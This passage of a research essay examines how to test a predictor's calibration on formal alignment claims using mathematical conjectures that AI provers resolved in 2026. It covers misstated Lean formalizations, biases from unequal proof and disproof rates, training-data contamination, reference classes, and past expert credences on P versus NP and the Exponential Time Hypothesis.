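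For each ambiguous problem in their benchmark of Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the reading that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one. This works when an expert knows the purpose of a problem, but researchers who disagree about what honesty is would probably choose different readings of a claim about it.

### How much a credence in the formal statement supports

Call the formal statement T, and let B be the claim that T secures the intended property. A safety argument that relies on T needs both to hold. The chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing, so

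P(T and B) ≥ P(T) + P(B) − 1.

If P(T) is 0.95 and P(B) is 0.80, the probability that both hold is between 0.75 and 0.80, and it would be 0.76 if T and B were independent. This is the probability that the argument works. The probability of safety could be higher, because the system might be safe for some unrelated reason.

A proof of T would raise the bound only to 0.80, while increasing P(B) to 0.95 without a proof would raise it to 0.90. If deployment is worthwhile only above 0.999, as in the earlier example, and the case for safety rests on this argument alone, a proof of T is not enough unless P(B) is above 0.999.

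A predictor's calibration on whether formal alignment statements are true gives no evidence about whether those statements would make an AI system safe. Suppose a predictor gives a credence of 0.95 to each of 1,000 such statements, and 950 of them are true. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on these statements, whether 900 of the true ones would make an AI system safe or none would.

Rewriting the formal statement often raises one probability and lowers the other. ARC could prove the version about triangles, so P(T) is 1, but the result supports almost no conclusion about neural networks. A statement about every trained network and every possible input would support much more but would be much less likely to be true. Someone who picks alignment conjectures by the predictor's credence in T will therefore tend to pick weak ones.

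B claims both that the formal statement matches what its author meant and that what the author meant is enough for safety. If each claim has a probability of 0.9, both hold with probability at least 0.8. Mathematicians can check the first claim, and recent work gives some idea of how often it is false.

### Two answers to the wrong questions

Khaitan and colleagues' study of open problems in geometric analysis included 92 entries that were still open when the model made its forecasts. Five of these had no definite true-or-false target faithful to the source. Three did not state a clear question. The other two, L2 and L30, were clearly stated but lacked a condition, and the model answered both.

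L2 concerns smooth, strictly convex functions f of two variables. Write D²f for the matrix of second derivatives of f, and let w = (det D²f)^a for some fixed number a. The equation is

Σ fⁱʲ wᵢⱼ = 0,

where fⁱʲ are the entries of the inverse of D²f and wᵢⱼ are the second derivatives of w. According to L2, if a is outside the interval from −2/3 to −1/3, and distances measured with D²f are complete (roughly, no path of finite length runs off the edge), then any f that solves the equation is quadratic.

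The number 0 is outside that interval. If a = 0, then w = 1 everywhere, its second derivatives are all 0, and every f solves the equation. The model's counterexample was

f(x, y) = (x² + y²)/2 + x⁴.

The determinant of D²f is 1 + 12x², which is always positive. Distances measured with D²f are at least as long as ordinary ones, so the completeness condition holds. The function is not quadratic, so it refutes L2 as written, but the mathematicians who posed the problem wanted to know about values of a for which the equation imposes a condition.

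L30 is about varifolds, which are generalized surfaces whose parts can carry different weights. A varifold is stationary if small deformations don't change its weighted area to first order. Suppose a stationary varifold touches a smooth minimal surface M at a point so closely that its weighted squared distance from M, added up within radius r of the point, shrinks faster than any power of r. L30 was the claim that the varifold must then lie inside M near that point.

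The model took M to be a flat plane and added parallel planes at heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, with weights e⁻⁴, e⁻¹⁶, e⁻⁶⁴, …. Each plane is stationary, so the stack is too. Infinitely many of the planes pass within any distance of the point, so the stack does not lie inside M. But the weights fall so quickly (the third is about 10⁻²⁸) that the contact is as close as L30 requires.

The original conjecture was about integral varifolds, whose weights are whole numbers. With such weights, infinitely many planes near the point would have infinite area, so this construction would be impossible. Khaitan and colleagues omitted the word "integral" from their version. They count both answers as failures because neither settles the intended conjecture.

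### Why misstated claims are common among resolved ones

Five of the 92 entries (about 5%) were faulty, but two of the 11 that the model answered (18%) were faulty, L2 and L30. The numbers are small, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. Mathematicians have usually tried the easy approaches to a conjecture before they call it open. A missing hypothesis or a vacuous condition can create an easy approach that nobody has tried, because it does not exist for the intended claim.

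The effect grows as the correctly stated problems get harder. Suppose 5% of a collection is misstated and a prover resolves 40% of those statements. If it also resolves 10% of the correctly stated ones, about 17% of its results concern misstated claims. If it resolves only 1%, the share is about 68%. Misstatements among the unresolved problems are also easier to miss, since there is no suspicious answer to prompt a check.

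This can distort a calibration test. A predictor that interpreted L2 as intended might give it a credence of 0.95. If the test recorded L2 as false, the predictor's squared error would be about 0.90, even if the intended conjecture is true. A predictor that accounted for the gap at a = 0 would score well, but its credence would be for a different claim from the intended one.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) also expects misstated conjectures to be easier to resolve. His benchmark contains 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean for an earlier study. Such conjectures are relatively easy to state correctly because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. People reviewed all 44 conjectures that the earlier system resolved and found no misstatements. If the 44 are independent, this result is still compatible with an error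 rate of almost 7% among resolved conjectures.

Adamczewski did not check the statements further, though he thinks some are probably wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them according to one proof checker. A second checker put the total at 144. It did not confirm the results for five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that had exhausted the first checker's resources. Such errors matter little when comparing models, since they are unlikely to favor one model strongly. They matter more in a calibration test, because a few wrong outcomes at high credences can decide the result.

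### Translating the Lean statement back

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the English original. Khaitan and colleagues therefore used back-translation. One model translated the Lean statement into literal mathematical English, with instructions to keep any errors. A separate model then compared this translation with the original English and listed discrepancies, such as wrong quantifiers, changed conclusions, missing hypotheses and conditions that might be vacuous.

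The check found two mistakes in an earlier draft, and the team corrected both. A statement about the area of a convex body's boundary omitted a change of scale, which would have made a convergence condition vacuous. The theorem for L30 left out the part about the varifold's weights not being whole numbers.

All 13 final Lean files passed the check, including those for L2 and L30. Presumably they passed because they match the team's written statements, which already lacked the missing conditions. For L30, the check restored the detail that shows why the counterexample misses the original conjecture, but it did not flag the conjecture's missing assumption. Catching that would have required comparing the statement with the original paper's assumptions or its author's intentions. Two models could also share a misunderstanding, in which case the comparison would show no discrepancy.

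For Adamczewski and Bloom, an expert did this work. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, reviewed each of the 18 statements that their software had translated into Lean. He could catch translations that missed the intended meaning, but few conjectures have a reader who knows them so well, and alignment conjectures may have none.

A Lean proof that passes the check may also be incomplete in the ordinary sense. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, does not yet contain much of the geometry these problems use. Where a fact was missing, Khaitan and colleagues added it as a named hypothesis, with a note on its informal meaning. For two linked problems about magnetic fields on curved spaces, for example, they assumed a compactness lemma and some classical inequalities, and Lean checked the rest of the argument. The formal theorem is then that the conclusion follows if these facts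 hold. If one of the facts was formalized incorrectly, the certificate is still valid but does not settle the conjecture.

L2 and L30 needed no such assumptions, because their counterexamples are explicit and Lean verified every property. Two of the most complete certificates in the study are therefore for answers it counts as failures.

Formalization can also correct mistakes. While formalizing a problem about hyperbolic geometry, the team found a sign error in a formula in the source.

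### Whether formal guarantees are the right target

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as empirical observations. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, AISI compares the situation with information theory, which the concept of entropy made far more tractable, and suspects that similar concepts could make some intractable problems in AI security approachable. A theorem can cover cases that testers would never encounter, including rare catastrophes. People can also discover that a precise conjecture is wrong, as ARC did with early versions of its own.

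The opposing view is that most of the risk lies in B, as the safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues illustrates. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause more than a set level of harm when used behind a guardrail. One assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare among all possible ones. The theorem also measures harm by the ideal posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal, and it excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The procedure for separating facts from people's assertions in the training data is so far only a list of requirements. Even if a predictor were right to give the theorem a credence of 0.999, a developer would still have to judge all these issues before relying on the theorem.

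For alignment claims as they stand, the second view seems stronger. Proofs are also getting cheaper. Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* reports average costs of $6 to $10 per conjecture that a model resolved. If AI can soon settle many formal alignment statements, T will be the easier part to establish and most of the remaining uncertainty will be about B. Formal statements are still worth writing. Bengio and colleagues could list what their theorem leaves out because they had stated it precisely, and nobody could write such a list for the claim "this training scheme yields an honest model".

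Researchers who use a predictor should therefore ask for separate credences in T and in B. They can already score part of B, because experts have judged whether particular Lean statements match the conjectures behind them. This would test whether the predictor can recognize a misstatement like L2, but not whether it can tell when a correctly stated theorem is enough to make an AI system safe. Researchers have hardly any outcomes for scoring that second ability.

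## Resolved conjectures as a test set

Mathematicians have proved or disproved many conjectures that were once open, which gives ordinary mathematics a supply of outcomes that alignment research lacks. A tester can pick a date, list claims that were open then, get the predictor's credence in each, and score the credences for claims that have since been resolved. The tester can either record the credences on that date and wait, or get them later from a predictor that has learned nothing from after that date.

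*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, a post on the forecasting blog Measure is unceasing, takes 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022 and estimates the chance that each would resolve by a given year. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a conjecture that has been open for n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of resolving in the next year, or 1% after 98 years. For the whole list, the 90% intervals were 6 to 16 resolutions within three years and 23 to 40 within ten. These forecasts are about resolution rather than truth, but a tester could record credences in the truth of the same conjectures. To avoid the wait, the author suggests taking Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as it stood in 2015 and checking which ones mathematicians have solved since.

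### How slowly conjectures resolve

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, estimates how long conjectures stay open. The group took conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. As is standard in survival statistics, the estimate counts a conjecture still open after 80 years as a wait of at least 80 years. The fraction still open halves about every 117 years. At that rate, only about 3% of conjectures resolve in five years, so a tester who wanted 300 outcomes in that time would need more than 10,000 conjectures.

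These are conjectures that people remember, and Bergal lists several ways this could distort the curve. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it, which would make waits look too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make waits look too long.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 resolved and 84 open. A constant 1% chance of resolution per year fits most of the data. That rate implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69, while Bergal's half-life implies an average wait of about 169 years. For the blog's 206 conjectures, Bergal's curve implies about 4 resolutions over three years and the 1% rate implies about 6. The midpoint of the blog's own interval is 11.

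Hisano and Sornette doubt that their data can support a meaningful conclusion. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so most of those on their list were fairly recent, leaving little time for long waits to be observed. The list also seems to omit many conjectures that were resolved within a few years or decades and never became famous. Despite these doubts, they offered a best guess of 41% that the P versus NP problem would be resolved by 2024, and it is still open. They count proofs and disproofs together, so their rate does not show whether true conjectures are resolved faster than false ones.

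### What AI provers changed in 2026

AI systems can now resolve conjectures in batches, and some batches come with a complete list of the problems attempted. That list matters because, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, people announce their successes but rarely their failures.

OEIS Open contains 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Researchers at Google DeepMind started with 2,649 open conjectures and used Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. They then dropped eight for technical reasons. Adamczewski set a limit of $50 per conjecture, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random subset of 100, with about as many disproofs as proofs. Spending ten times as much adds roughly ten percentage points to the share resolved.

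*Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports 160 resolved conjectures across all its experiments. If they were independent and a predictor assigned a credence of at least 0.99 to the correct answer for each, the 3/n rule would bound its error rate at about 1.9%. But they are not independent. Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures. Six of the most expensive proofs establish essentially the same congruence, which Peter Bala had conjectured for different sequences, so a predictor that relies on the pattern will get all six right.

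Adamczewski also advises skepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5, because the Lean version may be misstated. Deleting all of these conjectures would remove the misstated ones, but it would also remove easy conjectures that were stated correctly.

FrontierMath Erdős consists of harder problems. Thomas Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and apparent difficulty, and avoided pairs in which solving one would immediately settle the other. The exception is three conjectures about how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and there is one conjecture for each, so only one can be true.

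Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved one and disproved one, and the others resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to three proofs and two disproofs, at a cost of more than $220,000. Five outcomes are too few for a calibration test. However, by 29 October 2026, less than three months after the benchmark was created, Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, had listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by somebody. At the rate in Bergal's data, the expected number after three months would have been about 0.1.

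Neither collection is a random sample of what mathematicians conjecture. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) came closer to one in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They gathered conjectures from mathematics preprints, most of them posted since February 2026, and used language models to remove those that were not open. They then drew 200 of the remaining papers at random and took one conjecture from each. OpenAI models attempted these conjectures in up to three passes, with the failed attempts from earlier passes supplied to later ones.

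The models proposed proofs of 55 conjectures and counterexamples to 70, leaving 75 unresolved. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of the proposals, but no experts checked them and the proofs were not written in Lean. Many of the counterexamples seem to work only because the conjecture's statement left out an assumption. These results are therefore less reliable as outcomes than the Lean proofs, but more informative about ordinary conjectures.

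### When false claims resolve faster

A single number can refute a claim about all whole numbers, while a proof has to cover infinitely many cases. False claims of this kind may therefore resolve sooner than true ones. If so, a calibration test that scores only resolved claims will mismeasure the predictor's calibration.

Suppose a predictor gives a credence of 0.8 to each of 1,000 claims, and exactly 800 of them are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. Over some period, 5% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones are resolved, giving 40 proofs and 40 disproofs. Only half of the resolved claims are true, so the predictor appears overconfident by 0.3.

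In general, let π be the share of claims that are true, and let t and f be the rates at which true and false claims resolve. The share of resolved claims that are true is

q = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

The same relation is simpler in odds:

q / (1 − q) = [π / (1 − π)] × (t / f).

In the example, the true odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio of the rates is 1 to 4, so the odds among resolved claims are even. The distortion disappears only if t and f are equal. Testing more claims makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the distortion.

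The Brier score does not correct this problem. On the 80 resolved claims, the well-calibrated predictor scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by a predictor that assigns 0.5 to every claim. Training the well-calibrated predictor on these outcomes would push its credences from 0.8 towards 0.5, even though 0.8 was correct.

Of the 920 claims that stay open, 760 (about 83%) are true. This share rises with each further round of attempts, and if ten rounds pass at the same rates, about 96% of the claims still open are true. A credence in a conjecture should therefore depend on how hard people have already tried to refute it, and an old record of resolved claims alone cannot provide that information.

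The three passes in Jenne and colleagues' study suggest that real data can shift in this way. Proofs made up 33 of the 82 proposed resolutions in the first pass (40%), 11 of 26 in the second (42%) and 11 of 17 in the third (65%). The third pass had few cases and also used a stronger model, so extra effort is not the only possible explanation for the rise. But a tester who stopped after the first pass would have estimated a lower share of true conjectures than one who scored only the hardest 17.

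### Correcting for unequal rates

A tester who knows the two rates can easily correct for the difference by weighting each resolved claim by 1 divided by the chance that a claim like it would resolve. In the example, each true claim counts 20 times and each false one 5 times, so the 40 proofs stand for 800 claims and the 40 disproofs for 200. The weighted share of true claims is then 80%, the correct figure. The unequal weights reduce precision somewhat. By the usual formula, these 80 claims are equivalent to about 59 equally weighted ones.

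The rates at which true claims get proved and false claims get disproved are hard to estimate. Suppose 4% of the claims ended in a proof, 4% in a disproof and 92% in neither. This would happen if 80% of the claims were true and the rates were 5% and 20%. It would also happen if half were true and both rates were 8%, or if 20% were true and the rates were 20% and 5%. The outcomes alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the tester has to estimate the rates another way. One option is to run the same prover on statements whose truth value is known to the tester but not available to the prover, and count how often it proves the true ones and disproves the false ones. This works only if those statements are about as hard as the conjectures.

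An error in the assumed resolution rates causes an error in the result. If the tester assumes that 10% of false claims resolve when the real rate is 20%, the weighted share of true claims comes out at 67%.

Resolution rates that are right on average can also mislead. Suppose false claims resolve at 20% overall, but most of the false claims to which the predictor gives 0.8 have enormous counterexamples, and false claims at that credence resolve at only 5%, the same rate as true claims. The 1,000 claims then produce 40 proofs and 10 disproofs, so the raw share of proofs is 80%, which is correct. Weighting by the overall rates raises it to 94%. To avoid this error, the tester needs separate rates for each level of credence, which requires more data at the high credences, where data are scarcest.

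Weighting resolved claims cannot account for claims that have no chance of resolving. If ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is true but independent of ZFC, conjectures like it will never be proved in ZFC. Weighting the proved claims then assumes that the predictor behaves the same way on the missing ones. The same problem arises in practice with any claim too hard for every available prover.

A tester who cannot justify any weights can still calculate limits on the share of conjectures that are true. If all the proposals in Jenne and colleagues' study are correct, at least 55 of the 200 conjectures are true and at most 130 are (the 55 plus the 75 unresolved), or between 27.5% and 65%. Even this wide range would show that a predictor whose average credence on these 200 conjectures was 0.9 was overconfident. For conjectures that resolve 3% of the time, the range would cover nearly every possible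 share, so a tester with a larger budget may do best to resolve more of one fixed list instead of starting another.

### Answers the predictor already knows

A credence tests a predictor's judgment only if the predictor hasn't seen the answer. The simplest safeguard is to use claims resolved after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The models in Adamczewski's study had cutoffs before the DeepMind researchers published their earlier resolutions of the same conjectures. For FrontierMath Erdős, the latest published cutoff among the models tested by 29 October 2026 was June 2026, before any of the 17 solutions appeared. This protection is lost when developers train new models on the published proofs, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* expects such contamination to become a problem over time. Testers can then remove every claim resolved before a new model's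 cutoff, which avoids contamination but makes the test smaller.

The predictor's tools also need a cutoff date. In the first pass of Jenne and colleagues' study, the models could search the web and made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture. In a test on resolved conjectures, a single search could find the proof. A fixed library avoids this. Adamczewski gave some of his models 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022 and no internet access.

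Some conjectures on a list of open problems may already have been settled without the tester knowing. Jenne and colleagues screened their collection twice for such cases, and the second screening alone removed 337 of 2,261 conjectures. But nine of the proofs in their sample still concerned conjectures that the original authors or other mathematicians had settled in a later preprint. The models gave an independent argument for three of the nine. If a predictor gives 0.97 to such a conjecture, it may be reproducing a known result, which a tester who believes the conjecture is open will mistake for a successful forecast.

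Wording can also reveal the answer. People now often call Catalan's conjecture Mihăilescu's theorem, after the mathematician who proved it in 2002, so a question that uses the new name reveals that the conjecture was proved. Authors also repair a conjecture once someone finds a trivial counterexample, which makes the current version more likely to be true than the version that was open at the chosen date. The tester should use the original wording. This is feasible for integer sequences because the encyclopedia keeps every revision of its entries, and Adamczewski used these histories to date nearly all of his conjectures.

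If the conjectures were resolved before a new model's training ended, the model may have been trained on the proofs. The tester can instead use an old model whose training ended before the proofs appeared. That model cannot have been trained on them, but people may no longer want to use it. Its calibration is only indirect evidence about the new model's, because the new model may be better at mathematics and more or less overconfident.

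Asking the new model to ignore everything after a certain date tests the right system, but the instruction does not erase what the model has learned. That knowledge would pull its credences towards the true answers and make it look more skillful. If it tries to compensate, it may give credences close to 0.5 and look more cautious than it is. The tester sees only the final credence and cannot tell how much each effect contributed. One check is to give the model the same instruction with claims that resolved after its real cutoff. If its discrimination is 0.95 on the earlier claims and 0.7 on the later ones, it was probably using answers it knew, although the later claims might also be harder.

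For anything that affects a safety decision, the old model seems the better choice. Developers who can afford it could instead train a copy of the new predictor on data that end at the chosen date. LawZero's design would make it easier to remove theorems proved after that date, since its training data mark proved theorems as facts. Developers would also have to remove later papers that use one of these theorems without mentioning that it was once a conjecture.

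Recording credences before anyone has an answer avoids all these problems, and the 17 Erdős solutions suggest that the wait for answers may now be months for some collections. The tester should record credences in every claim on the list, including those that seem hopeless. Otherwise the predictor could learn from the selection which claims people expect to be resolved.

### Which claims belong together

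A predictor's record also depends on which resolved claims the tester counts, known as the reference class. Most reference classes differ in how often claims are true and how soon they resolve.

A conjecture's fame, for example, may affect how likely it is to be resolved by a counterexample. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyzes a release in which OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372. Of these results, 78 (21%) were counterexamples, compared with 56% of the proposed resolutions in the random sample of preprints. The two figures are not quite comparable, since some of OpenAI's results settle only special cases and a general argument can also disprove a conjecture. But the gap is plausible, because mathematicians have usually searched for easy counterexamples to a major conjecture, whereas nobody may have tried to settle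 some of the conjectures in recent papers, as Jenne and colleagues point out.

Age has a similar effect, and so does the way a conjecture was found. *Prove or Disprove* presents conjectures found by scanning the encyclopedia of integer sequences for formulas that match the listed terms. Each had passed a check on those terms before anyone proposed it, while a conjecture based on an analogy may not have passed any such check. Field also matters, because the random sample contains more combinatorics than any other field, and a predictor's record there may not hold in geometry.

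The logical form of the claims can change the verdict on a predictor's calibration even when the predictor is equally good on every kind of claim. One of Bloom's 68 conjectures is that there are no three consecutive powerful numbers (numbers divisible by the square of each of their prime factors). A single triple would disprove it. Another is that some number above 24 has a certain property involving divisors, and a single such number would prove it. Search can therefore resolve the first kind of claim when it is false and the second kind when it is true.

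Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 1,000 claims of each kind, and 80% of each kind are true. Suppose also that 20% of the claims that a single example can settle are resolved, and 5% of the rest are.

| Form of claim | Resolved, true | Resolved, false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number has the property | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Some number has the property | 160 | 10 | 94% |
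| Both together | 200 | 50 | 80% |

A tester who looks only at claims of the first kind will wrongly conclude that the predictor is badly overconfident, and one who looks only at the second kind will wrongly conclude that it is too cautious. The combined record gives the right answer only because the two distortions happen to cancel out in this mixture. With twice as many claims of the first kind, the combined share would fall to about 73%.

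The tester should therefore choose the classes before seeing any outcomes and report how the result changes under other reasonable choices. Unequal resolution rates can produce a large difference in measured calibration between two classes even when the predictor is equally good on both. To check whether the predictor is actually worse on one class, the tester needs claims whose truth is known whether or not a prover can settle them.

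## How past credences on conjectures turned out

Mathematicians rarely state their beliefs about open problems as probabilities. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) mentions plenty of talk about betting on whether P equals NP, but says there is little data on other problems. The main records of expert opinion are three polls by the computer scientist William Gasarch and a list of probabilities by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams. Khaitan and colleagues collected forecasts from AI models, but these predict a model's own success rather than whether a conjecture is true.

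### Three polls about one question

Gasarch polled researchers on whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly find an answer whenever it can quickly check one. His third poll appeared in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, along with the results of the first two.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Neither | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
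| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

Among respondents who chose a side, the share for P ≠ NP hardly changed between the first poll and the third (last column). This casts doubt on the interpretation in *Guess Which Way?* (2024), which takes the rise from 61% to 88% of all respondents as a sign of growing confidence. A change in the poll's format may explain the rise. In 2002 people answered in their own words, and 22 said they didn't know. In 2019 they filled in an online form with fixed answers, and Gasarch suspects that many felt obliged to pick one.

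A vote share also differs from a credence. If every respondent had a credence of 0.8 in P ≠ NP, they would all vote for it and the poll would show 100%. In the 2019 poll, Fortnow and Dmytro Taranovsky both voted for P ≠ NP, and their votes counted the same. Fortnow compared people who think P = NP to people who think Elvis is still alive, while Taranovsky wrote that there was substantial uncertainty.

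Computational Complexity (2019), the blog that Gasarch writes with Fortnow, reports that the share who believed P≠NP rose to 99% among people who, in Gasarch's judgment, had thought about the problem a lot. But Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, names Dick Lipton as an accomplished complexity theorist who publicly advocates agnosticism. The 376 answers in the three polls all concern one question, which is still open. Resolving it would supply only one outcome, and nearly all of the voters would turn out right or wrong together.

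In the 2019 poll, Gasarch also asked a question that separates what people believe is true from what they expect a resolution to show. He asked those who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three eminent theorists telling them that somebody had resolved the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 72 still thought P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP.

Switching can be reasonable. Suppose someone's credence in P ≠ NP is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. If P = NP, a single clever algorithm could prove it at any time, while most researchers expect a proof of P ≠ NP to take a very long time. If a proof is 20 times as likely to have arrived by tonight when P = NP, news of a proof changes the odds to 19 to 20, and the credence falls to about 0.49. Gasarch said he would switch and was surprised that so few others did. Some respondents said they had a reason not to switch, because the three imagined visitors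 were known for believing P ≠ NP.

Respondents also predicted when P versus NP would be resolved, and some of those predictions have failed. In Gasarch (2002), five people expected a resolution between 2002 and 2009, and 12 expected one between 2010 and 2019. In 2010, *New Scientist* used the histories of 18 conjectures to estimate a roughly 50% chance of a resolution by 2024. The failed predictions do not count against anyone's belief that P ≠ NP.

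### Williams's probabilities

Williams gave actual numbers in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2018). Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), a post by Fortnow, reports three of them:

| Claim | Williams's credence |
|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 0.8 |
| NEXP = coNEXP | 0.8 |
| TC⁰ = NC¹ | 0.5 |

The second claim would mean, roughly, that every tautology with an easy description has a short proof. The third is that two different kinds of shallow circuit can solve exactly the same problems.

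Fortnow strongly disagreed with the first two figures. He thought a 20% chance that P = NP was nearly 20 percentage points too high, and he found NEXP = coNEXP hard to imagine. But he considered TC⁰ = NC¹ one of the more likely surprises, because TC⁰ captures neural networks with a fixed number of layers, and such networks had turned out to be very powerful.

According to a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, Williams called his credences "nothing too rigorous" and considered their relative sizes more important. On that view, a tester should judge his list mainly by its discrimination (whether true conjectures received higher credences than false ones). Measuring this requires several resolved conjectures, some true and some false.

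### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis settled

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true/false values for n variables can meet a list of conditions. Each condition names up to three variables and requires at least one of them to have the value stated for it. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that as the number of variables allowed in each condition grows, no algorithm can do much better than trying every combination.

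Researchers recorded their opinions of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and its strong form (SETH) shortly before AI systems refuted both. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) describes both as widely believed, especially ETH. *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?* (2025) also calls ETH widely believed but mentions some doubts about SETH. In his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from about 2014, Williams writes that he believes SETH is false and that this is a minority opinion.

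In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, which refutes ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this refutes SETH too, because SETH implies ETH.

Suppose a researcher who shared the common view had given ETH 0.9 and SETH 0.6. Both are false, so the squared penalties are 0.81 and 0.36. Williams did better on SETH because he believed it was false, which puts his credence below 0.5 and his penalty below 0.25. In 2018 he gave P ≠ NP a credence of 0.8. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so if his credences were consistent, he gave ETH at most 0.8 and his penalty was at most 0.64.

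Counting these as two failures would be misleading. Because SETH implies ETH, there were only three possibilities, and the researcher's credences give each a probability:

- both hypotheses are true: 0.6
- ETH is true and SETH is false: 0.3
- both are false: 0.1

The last possibility is the actual one, and its probability depends only on her credence in ETH. The logarithmic penalty for the combined outcome is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Scoring the two hypotheses separately would add 0.92 for SETH, although SETH could not have been true once ETH was false. The pair therefore counts as one observation. This also makes Williams's success on SETH less impressive, because only his credence in ETH affects his score. His specific doubts about SETH would have mattered if someone had refuted SETH but not ETH.

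The same algorithm counts the combinations of values that satisfy a formula, so it also refutes the counting version of ETH. A list of credences on all three hypotheses would contain three errors caused by one algorithm.

Many related entries are still open. Researchers had used ETH to show that other problems take a long time to solve, and those conclusions may be true even though ETH is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) bases many of them instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The hypothesis is that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithm is too slow to refute this, because its exponent eventually exceeds n to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99.

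Whether a credence in a hypothesis can now be scored depends on the hypothesis's exact wording. SETH limits each condition to k variables, but a variant without that limit is still open, as Brunner and colleagues note. Someone who wrote "SETH: 0.7" with the variant in mind has not yet been proved wrong.

Experience with real formulas could hardly have revealed that ETH was false. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. The slow decline of the exponent helps explain why. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is about 0.97n for a million variables and still 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰. Decades of failure to find a fast method were good evidence that 3-SAT is hard in practice,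 but ETH was a claim about running time as the number of variables grows without bound.

### Other conjectures resolved in 2026

Lipton and another theorist, Emanuele Viola, had argued against the consensus on P versus NP, saying that past surprises were a reason to doubt conventional wisdom. In his 2018 post, Fortnow replied that they had picked out a few surprising results and ignored the vast majority of theorems, which went the way people expected. He also wrote that complexity theory had seen no surprise as big as the early ones since the early 1990s.

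Many theorists would count the refutation of ETH as such a surprise. It does not show that Fortnow was wrong about most theorems, but about 25 years without a surprise was weak evidence that none was coming. If surprises arrive independently, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of one each year.

AI systems resolved several other famous conjectures in 2026:

| Conjecture | Earlier opinion or evidence | Outcome |
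|---|---|---|
| Unit distance: a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | Paul Erdős proposed it in 1946 | False |
| Jacobian: a simple test guarantees that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse | In 1997 Arno van den Essen discussed suspicions that it fails in high dimensions | False in three or more dimensions |
| Polynomial Hirsch: a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron | In 2010 Francisco Santos refuted a stricter version | False |
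| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann called it "very probable" in 1859, but J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed it false | True |
| VP ≠ VNP: an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP | Leslie Valiant introduced the two classes in 1979 | True |

None of these opinions was stated as a probability, and proposing a conjecture is only a rough sign of believing it. If someone had assigned a probability of 0.9 to each of the five conjectures, her Brier score would be 0.49, almost twice the 0.25 she would get by always answering 0.5 (lower is better).

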